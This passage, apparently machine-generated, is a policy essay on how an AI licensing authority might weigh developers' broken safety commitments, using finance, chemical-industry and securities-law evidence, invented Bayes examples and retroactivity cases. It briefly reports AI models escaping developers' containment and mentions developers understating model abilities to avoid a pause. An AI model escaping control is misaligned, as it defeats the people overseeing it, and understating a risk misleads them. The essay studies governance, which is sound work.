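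Anthropic's court fight with the Defense Department over its designation as a "supply chain risk" would be hard for any of these arrangements to handle. A licensing authority that treated the designation as proof of bad character would be using another part of the government's accusation as evidence before a judge had ruled on it, but one that ignored the matter might miss a real security problem. The authority could record the designation as a disputed allegation, set out the department's reasons and Anthropic's answer, and revise the entry when the courts decide. The designation alone doesn't show whether Anthropic broke a safety promise, so the authority would need separate evidence before recording a breach.

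## Testing whether a record predicts future conduct

An authority would compile this record to forecast how a company will behave once it holds a licence, but the record may not predict this. If developers that broke promises in 2024 obey licence conditions as well as other developers do, refusing them licences would protect nobody.

No published study appears to link AI developers' broken commitments to later harm or legal violations. The closest, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how far companies had carried out their promises but did not test whether low scores predicted either outcome.

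A test based on public information would associate higher scores with more accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores, and as of July 2026 they were also the only developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. This is probably because openness raises a company's score and also brings its accidents to light, not because companies that keep their promises have more accidents.

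Researchers would need official findings on whether companies kept their earlier promises, and officials would have to settle those findings before the later events so that hindsight could not bias them. Researchers would also need a measure of later conduct that does not depend on what each company chooses to reveal, such as audits on the same schedule for everyone. The study would have to adjust for how many powerful models each company releases, since a company that releases more has more chances to go wrong.

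There are very few developers to study. Suppose that eight out of sixteen had poor records and eight had good ones, and that four later violated their licences, three of them from the group with poor records. If records had no predictive value, at least three of the four violators would still come from that group 28% of the time by chance. Counting model releases instead of companies would give a larger sample, but releases by the same company aren't independent cases.

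California's SB 53 may eventually allow a better test. Researchers could compare each developer's record on voluntary commitments through 2025 with whether it later violated the law. That would take several years, and the state would have to investigate companies with good records as thoroughly as the others. Until then, an authority has to rely on evidence from other industries.

### Financial advisers who offend again

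The best figures come from American finance. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015, using the public register of FINRA, the body that Congress authorised to supervise brokers. The register has 23 categories of disclosure, some of them harmless, such as unsuccessful complaints. The study counted six as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' final decisions and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award.

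In an average year, 0.60% of advisers had new misconduct. The rate was 2.40 percentage points higher among those with earlier misconduct, which made them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The comparison was between advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so firms selling riskier products or having angrier customers can't explain the difference. Of the current advisers with any misconduct, 27% had offended at least twice, compared with about 2% expected from bad luck alone.

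The risk fell from 11% in the first year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth. The first figure may be too high because, as Egan and colleagues note, one episode can lead to several disclosures spread over more than one calendar year. This is less likely to explain why the risk was still raised in the ninth year.

Roughly 3% of advisers with a record had new misconduct in a given year, so predicting it for all of them would be wrong about 97 times out of 100. A customer loses little by avoiding them all, since there are plenty of other advisers. An authority with only a handful of applicants would lose much more by treating every company with a record as a future offender.

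These were also individuals who had broken legal or professional duties, whereas an AI developer is an organisation of thousands of people that missed a target it had set for itself. The five-fold figure therefore can't be applied to AI developers. A more useful finding from the study is that advisers were more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives and officers had misconduct records. Such executives may tolerate misconduct, or they and their staff may choose one another. Either way, an official examining an AI developer's breach should find out how senior the people who approved it were, and whether they still make those decisions.

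### Chemical companies that promised to do better

The main American trade association for chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The programme required no outside check, and in its first decade the association expelled no member for falling short. AI developers' safety frameworks have much the same design.

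King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the Responsible Care program cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies did. They used the emissions that 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's total with the amount expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business.

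Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and once in the programme they improved no faster than firms outside it. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but this stricter test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and so appeared to pollute more than they did. Members were still improving, as the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

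For AI, this is mainly evidence about how much credit a company should get for signing a commitment. A signature on the Seoul commitments or the 2026 accord is weak evidence of fitness by itself, because a company with a safety problem may have the most to gain from signing. The study is much less informative about broken promises, because it compared members with non-members rather than members that followed the codes with members that ignored them. It also relied on pollution data that the law required every large factory to report, and AI has no comparable measure.

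*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is closer to the authority's problem because it examines when organisations follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. Those with a history of poor legal compliance were significantly less likely to do so. A licensing authority wants to make the reverse inference, from broken voluntary commitments to future legal compliance. This is reasonable up to a point, because if poor compliers keep fewer promises, the companies that break promises will include more than their share of poor compliers. But the study doesn't show how much more, or whether the same holds for companies that have never had a regulator.

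The research also found, according to Ruvinsky's summary in *Virtue or Else*, that regulators' attention did more than their threats to make firms keep these promises. Short told her that activists could help by providing "another set of eyeballs". Watchdogs such as the Midas Project already monitor AI developers in this way.

### Whether owning up is a good sign

Some developers report their own failures. Anthropic listed evaluations it had finished late, and OpenAI published its disputed interpretation of its framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An official would want to know whether such candour predicts better conduct.

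Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied American firms that voluntarily reported their own legal violations to regulators. The regulators treated a report as a sign that the firm was policing itself, and moved enforcement elsewhere. Firms that had reported violations and committed to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified.

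In an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean compliance records, and none among those with more troubled histories. That doesn't prove there was no effect, but a regulator would have had little basis for trusting a troubled facility just because it had reported its own violations.

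These factories had a legal record that regulators could look up, which most AI developers don't have yet. Telling a regulator about a violation it might punish is also different from mentioning a missed target in a long technical document. An authority could reasonably give a developer some credit for disclosing a failure promptly and completely, but it should give less if the developer has already disclosed the same failure twice.

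### Companies that offend again

Research on repeat offending by companies also shows that a count of offences can mislead. *Pinpointing persistent polluters* examined companies in England that the Environment Agency pursued between 2000 and 2016. Large companies, utilities and new companies were more likely to offend again. Knowing whether a company was fined for its first offence did not help predict whether it would commit another.

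Size may predict repeat offending partly because a large company runs more sites and so has more opportunities to break the rules. Google and OpenAI similarly have more opportunities to breach their commitments, because they release many models and publish long policies. A small developer could take the same care and have far fewer breaches. But given the result for new companies, a developer with no history may be a greater risk than one with a few old failures.

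Formal records can also miss most repeat violations. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues took serious violations of 91 common workplace-safety standards at American factories between 1992 and 2002 and checked whether inspectors found a violation of the same standard at a later visit. They found considerably more recurrence than inspectors' rare use of the official "Repeat" label suggests. An AI authority that waited for someone else to declare a developer a repeat offender would probably miss repeat breaches too. It should check for itself whether two breaches have the same cause, such as an evaluation team that never has enough time before a release.

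The definition of reoffending can change which companies look worse. American prosecutors sometimes spare a company a conviction if it agrees to reform, under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. *Crime and Punishment* found that these agreements were associated with less later misconduct punished by the Justice Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission. But companies with agreements were more likely to violate regulations afterwards than companies that had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors choose who gets an agreement, so the two groups may have differed from the start. An official who says a developer is likely to "offend again" therefore has to specify the offence. For a licence, the relevant offence is probably evading its conditions.

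### Why the kind of breach matters more than the count

None of these studies provides a figure for how well past breaches predict an AI developer's future conduct, but a simple calculation can show which facts would matter most. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates about any real company.

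Suppose there is a 30% chance that an applicant would evade its licence conditions. Call such a company unreliable. Suppose also that 80% of unreliable companies have broken some voluntary commitment, but that 60% of reliable companies have too, because the promises were new and difficult and the companies were in a hurry. An official then finds a breach. The chance that the applicant is unreliable becomes

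(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66, or about 36%.

The official has learned very little. Now suppose the company also hid its breach, for instance by telling the public it had run a test that it had skipped. If 40% of unreliable companies have a concealed breach and only 5% of reliable ones do, finding one raises the chance that the company is unreliable to about 77%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 imaginary applicants.

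| What the official finds | Unreliable companies (300) | Reliable companies (700) | Chance that the applicant is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one breach | 240 | 420 | 36% |
| A concealed breach | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| No breach of any kind | 60 | 280 | 18% |

A concealed breach is much stronger evidence that a company is unreliable than an ordinary breach, even though it is less common among unreliable companies. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often unreliable companies do something than reliable ones. That ratio is 80 to 60, or 1.33, for an ordinary breach and 40 to 5, or 8, for a concealed one.

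Enough ordinary breaches could in theory provide as much evidence as a single concealed one. If each breach were independent and had the same ratio of 1.33, it would take more than seven. But breaches are rarely independent. Seven late safety reports from one understaffed team are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, so an official who counted them separately would be far too confident.

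The result depends heavily on the 5%. If officials often mistook confusion for concealment, and gave 20% of reliable companies that label, the 77% would fall to 46%. Hearing a company's explanation before deciding that it hid something is therefore more accurate as well as fairer. Officials should also write down their assumptions before they open any applicant's file, or they could pick whichever figures produced the answer they wanted.

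None of the public cases examined so far has been proven to involve concealment, although Google's two answers about Deep Think might turn out to be misleading. So most of what an authority could currently prove about these developers is the weaker kind of evidence.

### Would a penalty change the company's behaviour?

A developer could object that breaking these promises carries no penalty, whereas breaking a licence condition could put it out of business. A company that breaks voluntary promises may still take great care to meet licence conditions. The nuclear industry gives this objection some support. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Its members knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission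 backed it and could punish them. Nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical companies, so enforcement may not explain all of the difference.

The objection is a good reason to start from a lower probability of evasion. If the threat of losing a licence meant that only 10% of applicants would evade the conditions, and the other assumptions stayed the same, an ordinary breach would raise the chance that an applicant would evade them to only 13%, while a concealed breach would raise it to 47%.

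A penalty deters a company only if it expects to be caught. If officials rely on a developer's own reports, a licensed developer could break the rules almost as freely as it could break a voluntary promise. A history of misleading people should therefore worry an authority more than a history of missed deadlines.

Some evidence also suggests that misconduct carries over from one area to another. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* found that companies penalised for breaking non-financial regulations were more likely to have to correct their published accounts, in the same year and later. Larger penalties were associated with more corrections. The pattern remained when the researcher compared penalised companies with similar ones. But both kinds of rule were already law, so the study doesn't directly test whether breaking a voluntary promise predicts breaking a legal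 duty.

### New managers and old breaches

A company can also say that the people responsible have left. Time and turnover weaken the evidence, as the falling risk among financial advisers suggests. If a new chief executive has replaced the managers who released a model without the tests the company had promised, that release is a poorer guide to what the company will do next.

Officials should still check who left. Dismissing an engineer who missed a deadline changes little if the executive who set an impossible schedule is still in charge. People also take their habits to new employers. Egan and colleagues found that about half of financial advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those dismissed were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that employed more people with misconduct records. An authority that looked only at companies would lose track of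 a manager who moved from one applicant to another.

Mergers raise the same difficulty. According to Hausfeld's *99 Antitrust Problems*, the economist John Connor would attribute a company's price-fixing to whichever firm later acquired it. Under a similar rule, the SpaceX companies that now develop Grok would inherit xAI's record. That would stop a developer from shedding its history by reorganising. The new owner may still behave differently from the old one, so the authority should keep the entry on file and then ask whether the same people still decide when to release a model. It should separately examine any proof the company offers that it has reformed.

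### When every applicant has the same fault

If all the applicants have broken the same kind of promise, the breach can't help an authority choose between them. In the example, a breach equally common among reliable and unreliable companies would leave the chance at 30%.

A single malpractice claim reveals little about an American doctor, because more than half of all doctors eventually face one. Egan and colleagues note that doctors face claims at a rate of about 1% a year, which is close to the rate of misconduct among financial advisers, but only about 7% of advisers have a misconduct record. Late reports and weakened pause commitments are now so widespread among the leading AI developers that they look more like malpractice claims than adviser misconduct.

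The objection is right that the four developers that weakened their pause commitments are hard to rank on that basis. But a licensing authority has to decide whether each applicant is fit, and all of them could fall short. Together, the four cases give an authority reason to doubt that any leading developer would make a large sacrifice to keep a promise while its rivals carried on, and so to raise its starting estimate of the risk that each will break such a promise.

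Companies that broke the same commitment may have handled it differently. One developer may have warned that a report would be late and explained why, while another said nothing until a journalist asked. An official comparing the two would learn more from how each behaved in the weeks around the deadline than from the fact that both missed it.

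## Allowing for the incentive to promise less

Only developers that made promises can have a record of breaking them. A company that published twenty precise commitments is much easier to catch in a breach than one that published a page of good intentions. If the authority penalises the precise company, other developers will learn to promise less, and outsiders will know less about what any of them intend to do.

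### Two invented applicants

Suppose two developers of similar size, Alder and Birch, apply for the same licence. Alder made 20 specific promises, and documents show that it kept 17. It missed the other three by publishing two safety reports late and releasing one model before its outside testers had finished. Birch made four promises, such as to test its models responsibly and to take security seriously. Nobody can show whether Birch kept or broke any of them. Inspectors then check both companies for the same ten basic safeguards.

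| Measure | Alder | Birch | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven breaches | 3 | 0 | Birch |
| Proven breaches as a share of promises | 15% | 0% | Birch |
| Promises proven kept | 85% | 0% | Alder |
| Safeguards in place, out of ten | 8 | 3 | Alder |

Counting breaches gives developers the worst incentive, because every extra promise can only hurt them. With a rate, which looks fairer, the developer that comes out ahead depends on whether officials measure promises broken or promises kept. Developers can also improve their rate by adding easy promises. If Alder added 40 and kept them all, the share of its promises that it broke would fall from 15% to 5%, but no one would be safer.

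Birch's clean record would be weak evidence even if officials could check its promises. A company with a 15% chance of breaking each promise has a 52% chance of keeping four out of four, but only a 4% chance of keeping twenty out of twenty.

The safeguards are the authority's best evidence of present danger, and inspecting them could have produced the opposite result. If Birch had nine safeguards in place, it would look like a careful company that dislikes making public promises. But an inspection covers a short period, and the authority also needs to know whether a company keeps its safeguards when they become expensive. It has some evidence of this from Alder's history but none from Birch's. The inspection results would also be the hardest row of the table to fill in today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their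 frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

### How developers might respond

A developer that expects its promises to count against it might make fewer of them, or word them so loosely that nobody could prove a breach. It might also keep a rule that has proved wrong, because changing it would look like a retreat. No licensing authority has yet used a developer's record of broken commitments, so the evidence about AI developers is mostly what insiders say. There is more data on companies' financial forecasts and climate pledges, but these are different kinds of statement.

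#### Fewer promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, helped METR design the first safety frameworks in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. He now generally favours making fewer commitments when a company can't tell what they might require.

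Anthropic's public promise on outside review, for example, is smaller than its plan. Karnofsky says the company wants regular outside reviews of its risk reports as soon as possible, but it has committed to them only at a very high level of capability, partly because it might not find a suitable reviewer sooner.

This is one person's account, and he was defending a change he had championed. Competition could also lead developers to promise less, even without a regulator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the market gives its rivals a reason to do the same. If developers promised less after an authority started counting breaches, it would be hard to tell whether the counting or the competition had caused the change.

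American securities law has faced a similar problem for decades, because shareholders may sue a company whose profit forecast proves wrong. *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?* (Skinner, 1995) concluded that fear of liability often stopped managers from publishing forecasts. Later that year Congress gave forecasts a "safe harbor", meaning protection from some of these lawsuits. According to Newswise, Kasznik, Nelson and Johnson compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996 and found that companies issued them significantly more often after the change. The Securities and Exchange Commission had reported that the law made little difference.

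Later studies conflict on how legal risk affects disclosure. Houston and three colleagues found that less legal risk led to less disclosure. They studied the effects of a 1999 ruling that made shareholder lawsuits harder to win in California and eight other western states, matching 467 companies there with similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, the two groups published forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). But Bourveau, Lou and Wang found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2017) that companies disclosed more after state laws restricted another kind of shareholder lawsuit.

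Houston and his colleagues suggest why the effect can go either way. Shareholders can sue a company over a misleading statement, which encourages silence, but also over bad news it failed to share, which encourages openness. An AI authority that penalised developers for breaking promises but not for failing to make them would encourage only silence.

Canada tightened its rules on environmental claims in June 2024. Companies had to support claims about their business with an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law didn't define. Many companies heavily amended or withdrew their claims, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025). In its 2025 budget, quoted by CKOM, the government complained that the provisions were having "the opposite of the desired effect". In March 2026 Canada dropped the methodology requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases over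 such claims, the law firm Osler reported. The law was meant to get rid of false claims, and these accounts don't establish how many of the withdrawn claims were true.

The evidence that companies are hiding their climate goals, or "greenhushing", is also thin. Much of the press coverage is based on surveys by the consultancy South Pole, which found the practice in about a quarter of more than 1,400 companies. The NewClimate Institute points out that nobody independently checked the companies' answers. In a small university study, Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) found that companies with worse greenwashing scores told investors less after the European Union proposed its Green Claims Directive, but found no such link in what companies told consumers.

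Theory gives the objection more support. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built a mathematical model of an activist who punishes companies for publicising their environmental successes and hiding their failures. More pressure from the activist led companies that were expected to perform poorly to disclose more, but deterred those expected to perform well from disclosing at all. Lyon and Maxwell had noticed that activists denounced BP, which advertised its work on global warming, but focused less on Exxon, which loudly doubted the problem. The model can't establish how large the effect would be among AI developers, but it explains how a penalty aimed at hypocrites could silence a company like Alder.

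#### Vaguer promises

There is somewhat better evidence that legal risk makes companies less precise. In *Does Litigation Risk Shape Environmental Disclosure Decisions?*, Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2025) examined what managers said in conference calls after another company was sued over its environmental statements. The evidence on whether they said less overall was mixed, but they clearly talked more about the future and less about the past, which is easier to check. The result should be treated with some caution because the main analysis used only seven lawsuits, according to an earlier summary of the research, *Do Managers Factor Litigation Risk into Their Environmental Disclosure Decisions?*

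An AI developer could do the same by replacing a promise to publish test results within 30 days with an ambition to lead the industry in transparency by 2030. It would still have made a promise, but it would be years before anyone could show that the developer had broken it.

Bingyun Wang's doctoral dissertation, *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?*, studied the same 1999 ruling as Houston and his colleagues. When lawsuits became less likely, companies put more numbers and less descriptive text in their annual reports. The ruling therefore seems to have made companies less willing to make forecasts but more willing to give exact figures.

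AI frameworks were already vague before anyone proposed using them in licensing, so the authority would not be turning precise promises into vague ones. California's SB 53 may already encourage vagueness, because it fines companies for departing from their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to remove detail. No study appears to have tested whether companies have reworded their frameworks for these reasons.

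#### Reluctance to correct a policy

Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. In the meantime, he says, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the old policy's thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

This account mixes two pressures. The prospect of a pause would have tempted Anthropic to understate its models' abilities even if nobody minded revisions to its policy. Fear of criticism gave it a reason to keep a policy that Karnofsky considered harmful. An authority that penalises revisions would add to that fear, but forgiving revisions would not remove the temptation to understate a risk while a burdensome rule remained in force.

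There is little evidence of this effect apart from such testimony. The studies of forecasts and climate statements measure what companies publish, not how long they keep a bad rule.

### Why breaches should still count

A promise that a company can break without consequence is worth little, because an insincere company can make it as easily as a sincere one. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen (2026) found this problem with corporate climate pledges, where poor disclosure makes it almost impossible to tell companies that contribute from those that pretend to. If the authority ignored breaches, Alder's 17 kept promises would also lose their value as evidence.

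Karnofsky himself believes that promises can change how companies act. He credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, because teams across the company had to cooperate on a public goal. He says the original idea was that missing such a goal would be embarrassing. That embarrassment would disappear if outsiders treated every miss as unimportant.

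Developers also gained from their promises. One of Karnofsky's aims in 2023 was for companies' frameworks to influence regulation, and Williams and Freund describe these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers whose frameworks helped shape the law can't easily claim later that those frameworks were a private matter.

The trust they gained is harder to measure. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on Anthropic's promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who had acted on it. An official should ask for those specifics before treating reliance as an aggravating circumstance.

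Licensing could even encourage companies to promise too much. *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of research on environmental reporting, says that companies seeking approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their achievements. Licence applicants would be in a similar position, and some would presumably publish impressive commitments shortly before applying. Unless the authority later checked those commitments, it would reward the least sincere applicants. The objection therefore justifies rejecting a simple count, but not ignoring breaches.

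### Reducing the incentive

A mandatory baseline would remove much of the advantage of promising little. If the law required every applicant to finish outside testing before a release, Birch would have to do it just as Alder would. Fewer and vaguer promises would then do less harm on every subject the baseline covered. The drawbacks are that a badly designed rule would bind the whole industry and that companies might do only the minimum.

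The baseline could start where good practice is best understood. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the best and the typical framework in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework combining the best governance practices would score 75%, while the median framework scored 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation, combining the best practices would earn only 39%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades. A rule requiring an internal auditor therefore seems safer to write now than one setting a numerical limit on biological risk.

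Before such a baseline becomes law, the authority could publish a list of standard commitments and record which companies decline them. Suppose the list has twelve commitments, and Alder declines one and accepts eleven, of which it keeps nine and breaks two. Birch offers only its four vague promises, none of which matches the standard wording, so it is recorded as declining all twelve. Officials would then count silence against a company, as investors do under American securities law, and loose wording would not help Birch.

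Publishing a list of commitments and counting refusals makes the commitments less voluntary. Some companies would sign without meaning it, as heavy polluters may have done in the chemical industry's programme, and some commitments would suit a small developer badly. A company should be able to decline a commitment and explain what it does instead. The authority should also count refusals only from the day it publishes the list, because nobody had asked for these particular promises before then.

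Giving companies credit for prompt self-reporting would mainly reduce their incentive to make fewer promises. If Alder told the authority that a safety report would be late, explained the cause and gave a new date before anyone complained, officials could treat the delay as minor unless it exposed people to serious danger. Credit would do little to discourage vague promises, because a company that promised nothing definite has no missed commitment to report. It could also lead companies to admit failures without changing anything, which is another reason to give less credit for repeated failures.

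#### Protecting announced revisions

To keep developers from clinging to bad rules, the authority could promise not to count an announced revision against them if they give adequate reasons. The American safe harbor for forecasts is a useful model, with one serious flaw. Rosen (2007), in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, lists three ways for a company to gain its protection:

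- it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings;
- the statement is immaterial;
- the plaintiffs fail to establish that the defendants actually knew it was false.

Because any one of these is enough, the law, read literally, could protect a company that knew its forecast was false but attached a good warning. One lawyer for shareholders called such warnings a "license to lie", according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018).

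An AI authority should instead require a developer to meet all of its conditions for protection. The developer would have to announce the change before relying on it, identify the safeguard that people would lose, and give the evidence that led to the change. It would get no protection if managers had never intended to keep the promise, or if they used the revision to hide an earlier breach. Protection should also be narrower than it is for forecasts, since a company has more control over whether it runs a test than over next year's profits. It should never cover a false statement about the past, such as a claim to have run a test that the company skipped.

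The main drawback is that a developer could use the protection to escape a promise just before the promise would require it to stop a release. But denying protection to all late revisions would go too far, because companies often discover that a rule is faulty when they first have to apply it. A waiting period of perhaps 60 days would help. The developer could announce the change at once but would have to follow the old rule until the period ended, unless the authority agreed that the old rule was dangerous. This would delay some good corrections, but it would give outsiders time to object.

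#### Telling developers in advance

Advance notice would let developers know which promises count, how officials will read unclear wording and how to revise a commitment safely. Companies would be less reluctant to correct old policies because they could see that an honest correction would not ruin their applications. Canada's experience suggests that the notice has to be detailed. The law firm MLT Aikins' *Proposed legislation would scale back “anti-greenwashing” provisions in Competition Act* says that a lack of substantive guidance in the first six to twelve months caused "significant confusion" among businesses.

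However, notice alone could make the other two effects worse, because it would show developers' legal departments which sentences to delete. The authority should therefore publish the standard commitments on the same day, so that a company can see how deleting a promise will look. It could also give developers six months to make vague promises precise, or to withdraw unworkable ones with reasons, without losing credit for the changes. Earlier breaches would stay on the record. Some developers would still use those months to discard promises they could have kept, so the authority should finish archiving the old texts before it announces anything.

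## Choosing between refusal, conditions and no action

Once the record is complete and the developer has responded to it, the authority must decide what consequences the breaches should have. It could refuse the licence automatically, presume the developer unfit until it proves otherwise, weigh the breaches alongside all other relevant factors, attach conditions to the licence, or disregard the record. A statute can combine these options, for instance by presuming unfitness only after a concealed breach and leaving lesser breaches to officials' judgement.

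### Five ways to treat a bad record

Automatic refusal is the most predictable rule. Every developer knows in advance what will follow a breach, and officials can't make an exception for a company with political connections. But unless the statute makes distinctions, a report filed a day late counts the same as a faked safety test, and a company that has fixed the fault gets no credit for it. A legislature would need a narrow trigger, such as a finding that the applicant lied to the public about a safety test. The authority can rely on a conviction when the trigger is a crime, but it would have to hold a hearing to establish a broken promise, so the rule would save less time than it seems to.

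Under a rebuttable presumption, the authority must prove a serious breach, and the company must then show that it is fit anyway. This puts the burden of proving fitness on the company, which holds the documents, as American procurement rules do with contractors that recently performed badly. But the presumption can turn into automatic refusal if nobody knows what evidence would be enough. A small developer may also be unable to afford the auditors and lawyers needed for a rebuttal, while a large one can buy an impressive compliance programme that changes little. The statute would have to specify which breaches raise the presumption and what rebuts it. It should also give the authority a deadline, because a year's delay would have nearly the same effect as a refusal.

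Britain's Financial Conduct Authority treats past conduct as one factor among several. This approach suits the evidence on AI developers best, since the same breach can have very different causes at different companies. But it also lets officials reach almost any result by adjusting weights that nobody else sees. To limit this, the licensing authority would have to publish guidance before the first application and explain in each decision how much each breach counted. An applicant could then point to a rival that got its licence with a worse record.

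Licence conditions let the authority deal with a weakness without closing a business. If a company publishes its safety reports late, for example, the licence can forbid it to release a model until the report is out. This turns the old promise into a legal duty and tests any claim by the company that it would behave better under binding rules. But an authority may choose conditions to avoid a hard decision, and a company that deceived the public may also deceive whoever checks the conditions. The authority needs a legal power to set terms for individual companies, enough staff to check compliance, and penalties milder than revocation, because it will rarely revoke a licence if doing so would shut down a service that millions of people use.

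The authority could also give the record no weight and judge only the model and its present safeguards. Nobody would have to argue about what a blog post from 2023 meant, and developers would have no new reason to promise less. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress comes close to this. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A developer's broken promises are not among the grounds. (Anthropic would be one of the companies subject to the bill.)

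Ignoring a company's record makes sense only if the authority can see for itself what the company does after testing ends. Otherwise the authority will be relying on the company's assurances without considering whether the company kept its earlier ones.

### Past facts and retroactive punishment

A developer that loses its licence for breaking a promise it made in 2024 will say that the government is punishing it for something that was legal at the time. American and English courts have both dealt with versions of this complaint.

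In 1878 a New York court sentenced a doctor named Hawker to ten years in prison for performing an abortion. In 1893 the state made it an offence for anyone with a felony conviction to practise medicine, and three years later prosecutors charged him with treating a patient. Hawker argued that the state was adding to his old punishment. The Constitution forbids states to pass *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that increase the penalty for a crime after it was committed.

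In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hawker's $250 fine for practicing medicine after a felony conviction. It held that the state was "not seeking to further punish a criminal" and only wanted to protect patients from doctors of bad character. The Court accepted that such a ban sometimes "works harshly" and that an offender may have reformed, but held that the legislature could still apply it to every offender without examining individual cases. So a rule of automatic refusal isn't unconstitutional merely because it is based on past conduct or allows no exceptions.

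The past conduct must be relevant to the work, though. The Court distinguished *Cummings v. Missouri* and *Ex parte Garland*, in which a priest and a lawyer had to swear oaths about their past acts, and in the priest's case even his sympathies, to stay in their professions. The Court had treated those oaths as penalties because much of what they covered had no bearing on fitness for either job. Skipping a test for biological weapons clearly bears on whether a company should release another model. A refusal based on a company's failure to keep its White House promise to build systems that help with problems such as cancer would look much more like a penalty, because that promise has no bearing on the release.

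The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are statutes that punish particular people without a trial. If Congress wrote a fitness rule that covered only one unpopular developer, that developer would have a serious argument that the rule was a bill of attainder.

English law reaches a similar result with more room for judgement. In 1973 a Detroit court convicted Samuel Antonelli of burning a building. He left the country without serving his sentence and later worked as a property agent in Britain. A 1979 act of Parliament let a regulator ban unfit people from estate agency, and in 1991 the regulator banned him. Antonelli objected that his conviction was older than the act, and that before the act anyone could work as an estate agent.

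The England and Wales Court of Appeal ruled against Antonelli in *Antonelli v Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry* (1997). Lord Justice Beldam thought it "quixotic" to suppose that Parliament wanted to protect the public from someone convicted a week after the act began but not from someone convicted a week before. He admitted that a ban could be a "catastrophic hardship". But the conviction only allowed the regulator to consider a ban, and the regulator still had to decide whether Antonelli was unfit now. A large AI developer that has to apply for its first licence after years in business would be in a similar position.

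Beldam also quoted Lord Goddard, who reasoned in a 1957 case about a solicitor's clerk that a law isn't retrospective if it bars someone from future work because of past conduct, but would be if it penalised them for what they did before it was passed. By that test, an authority could refuse a licence because the managers who hid a failed evaluation still run the company, but it couldn't fine the company for hiding the failure before the law existed. A refusal that lasted a fixed number of years for each breach, whatever the company had done to put things right, would also start to look like a penalty.

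Neither judgment fits AI developers perfectly, because both men had committed serious crimes. The British act also let the regulator consider other misconduct, but only if it breached a duty owed under "any enactment, contract or rule of law", and most voluntary commitments create no such duty. A legislature that wants breaches of these commitments to count should therefore say so in the statute and specify how far back officials may look. *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*, an encyclopedia entry on the Supreme Court's *Landgraf* decision, reports that American courts presume a statute does not attach new consequences to earlier conduct. Congress can usually overcome the presumption by making its intention clear.

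How unfair it is to count a past breach against a developer also depends on the breach. A developer that published a report late can reasonably complain that it had no notice this would count against it, but no developer needs to be told that it shouldn't claim to have run a test it skipped.

### Proportion, reasons and appeal

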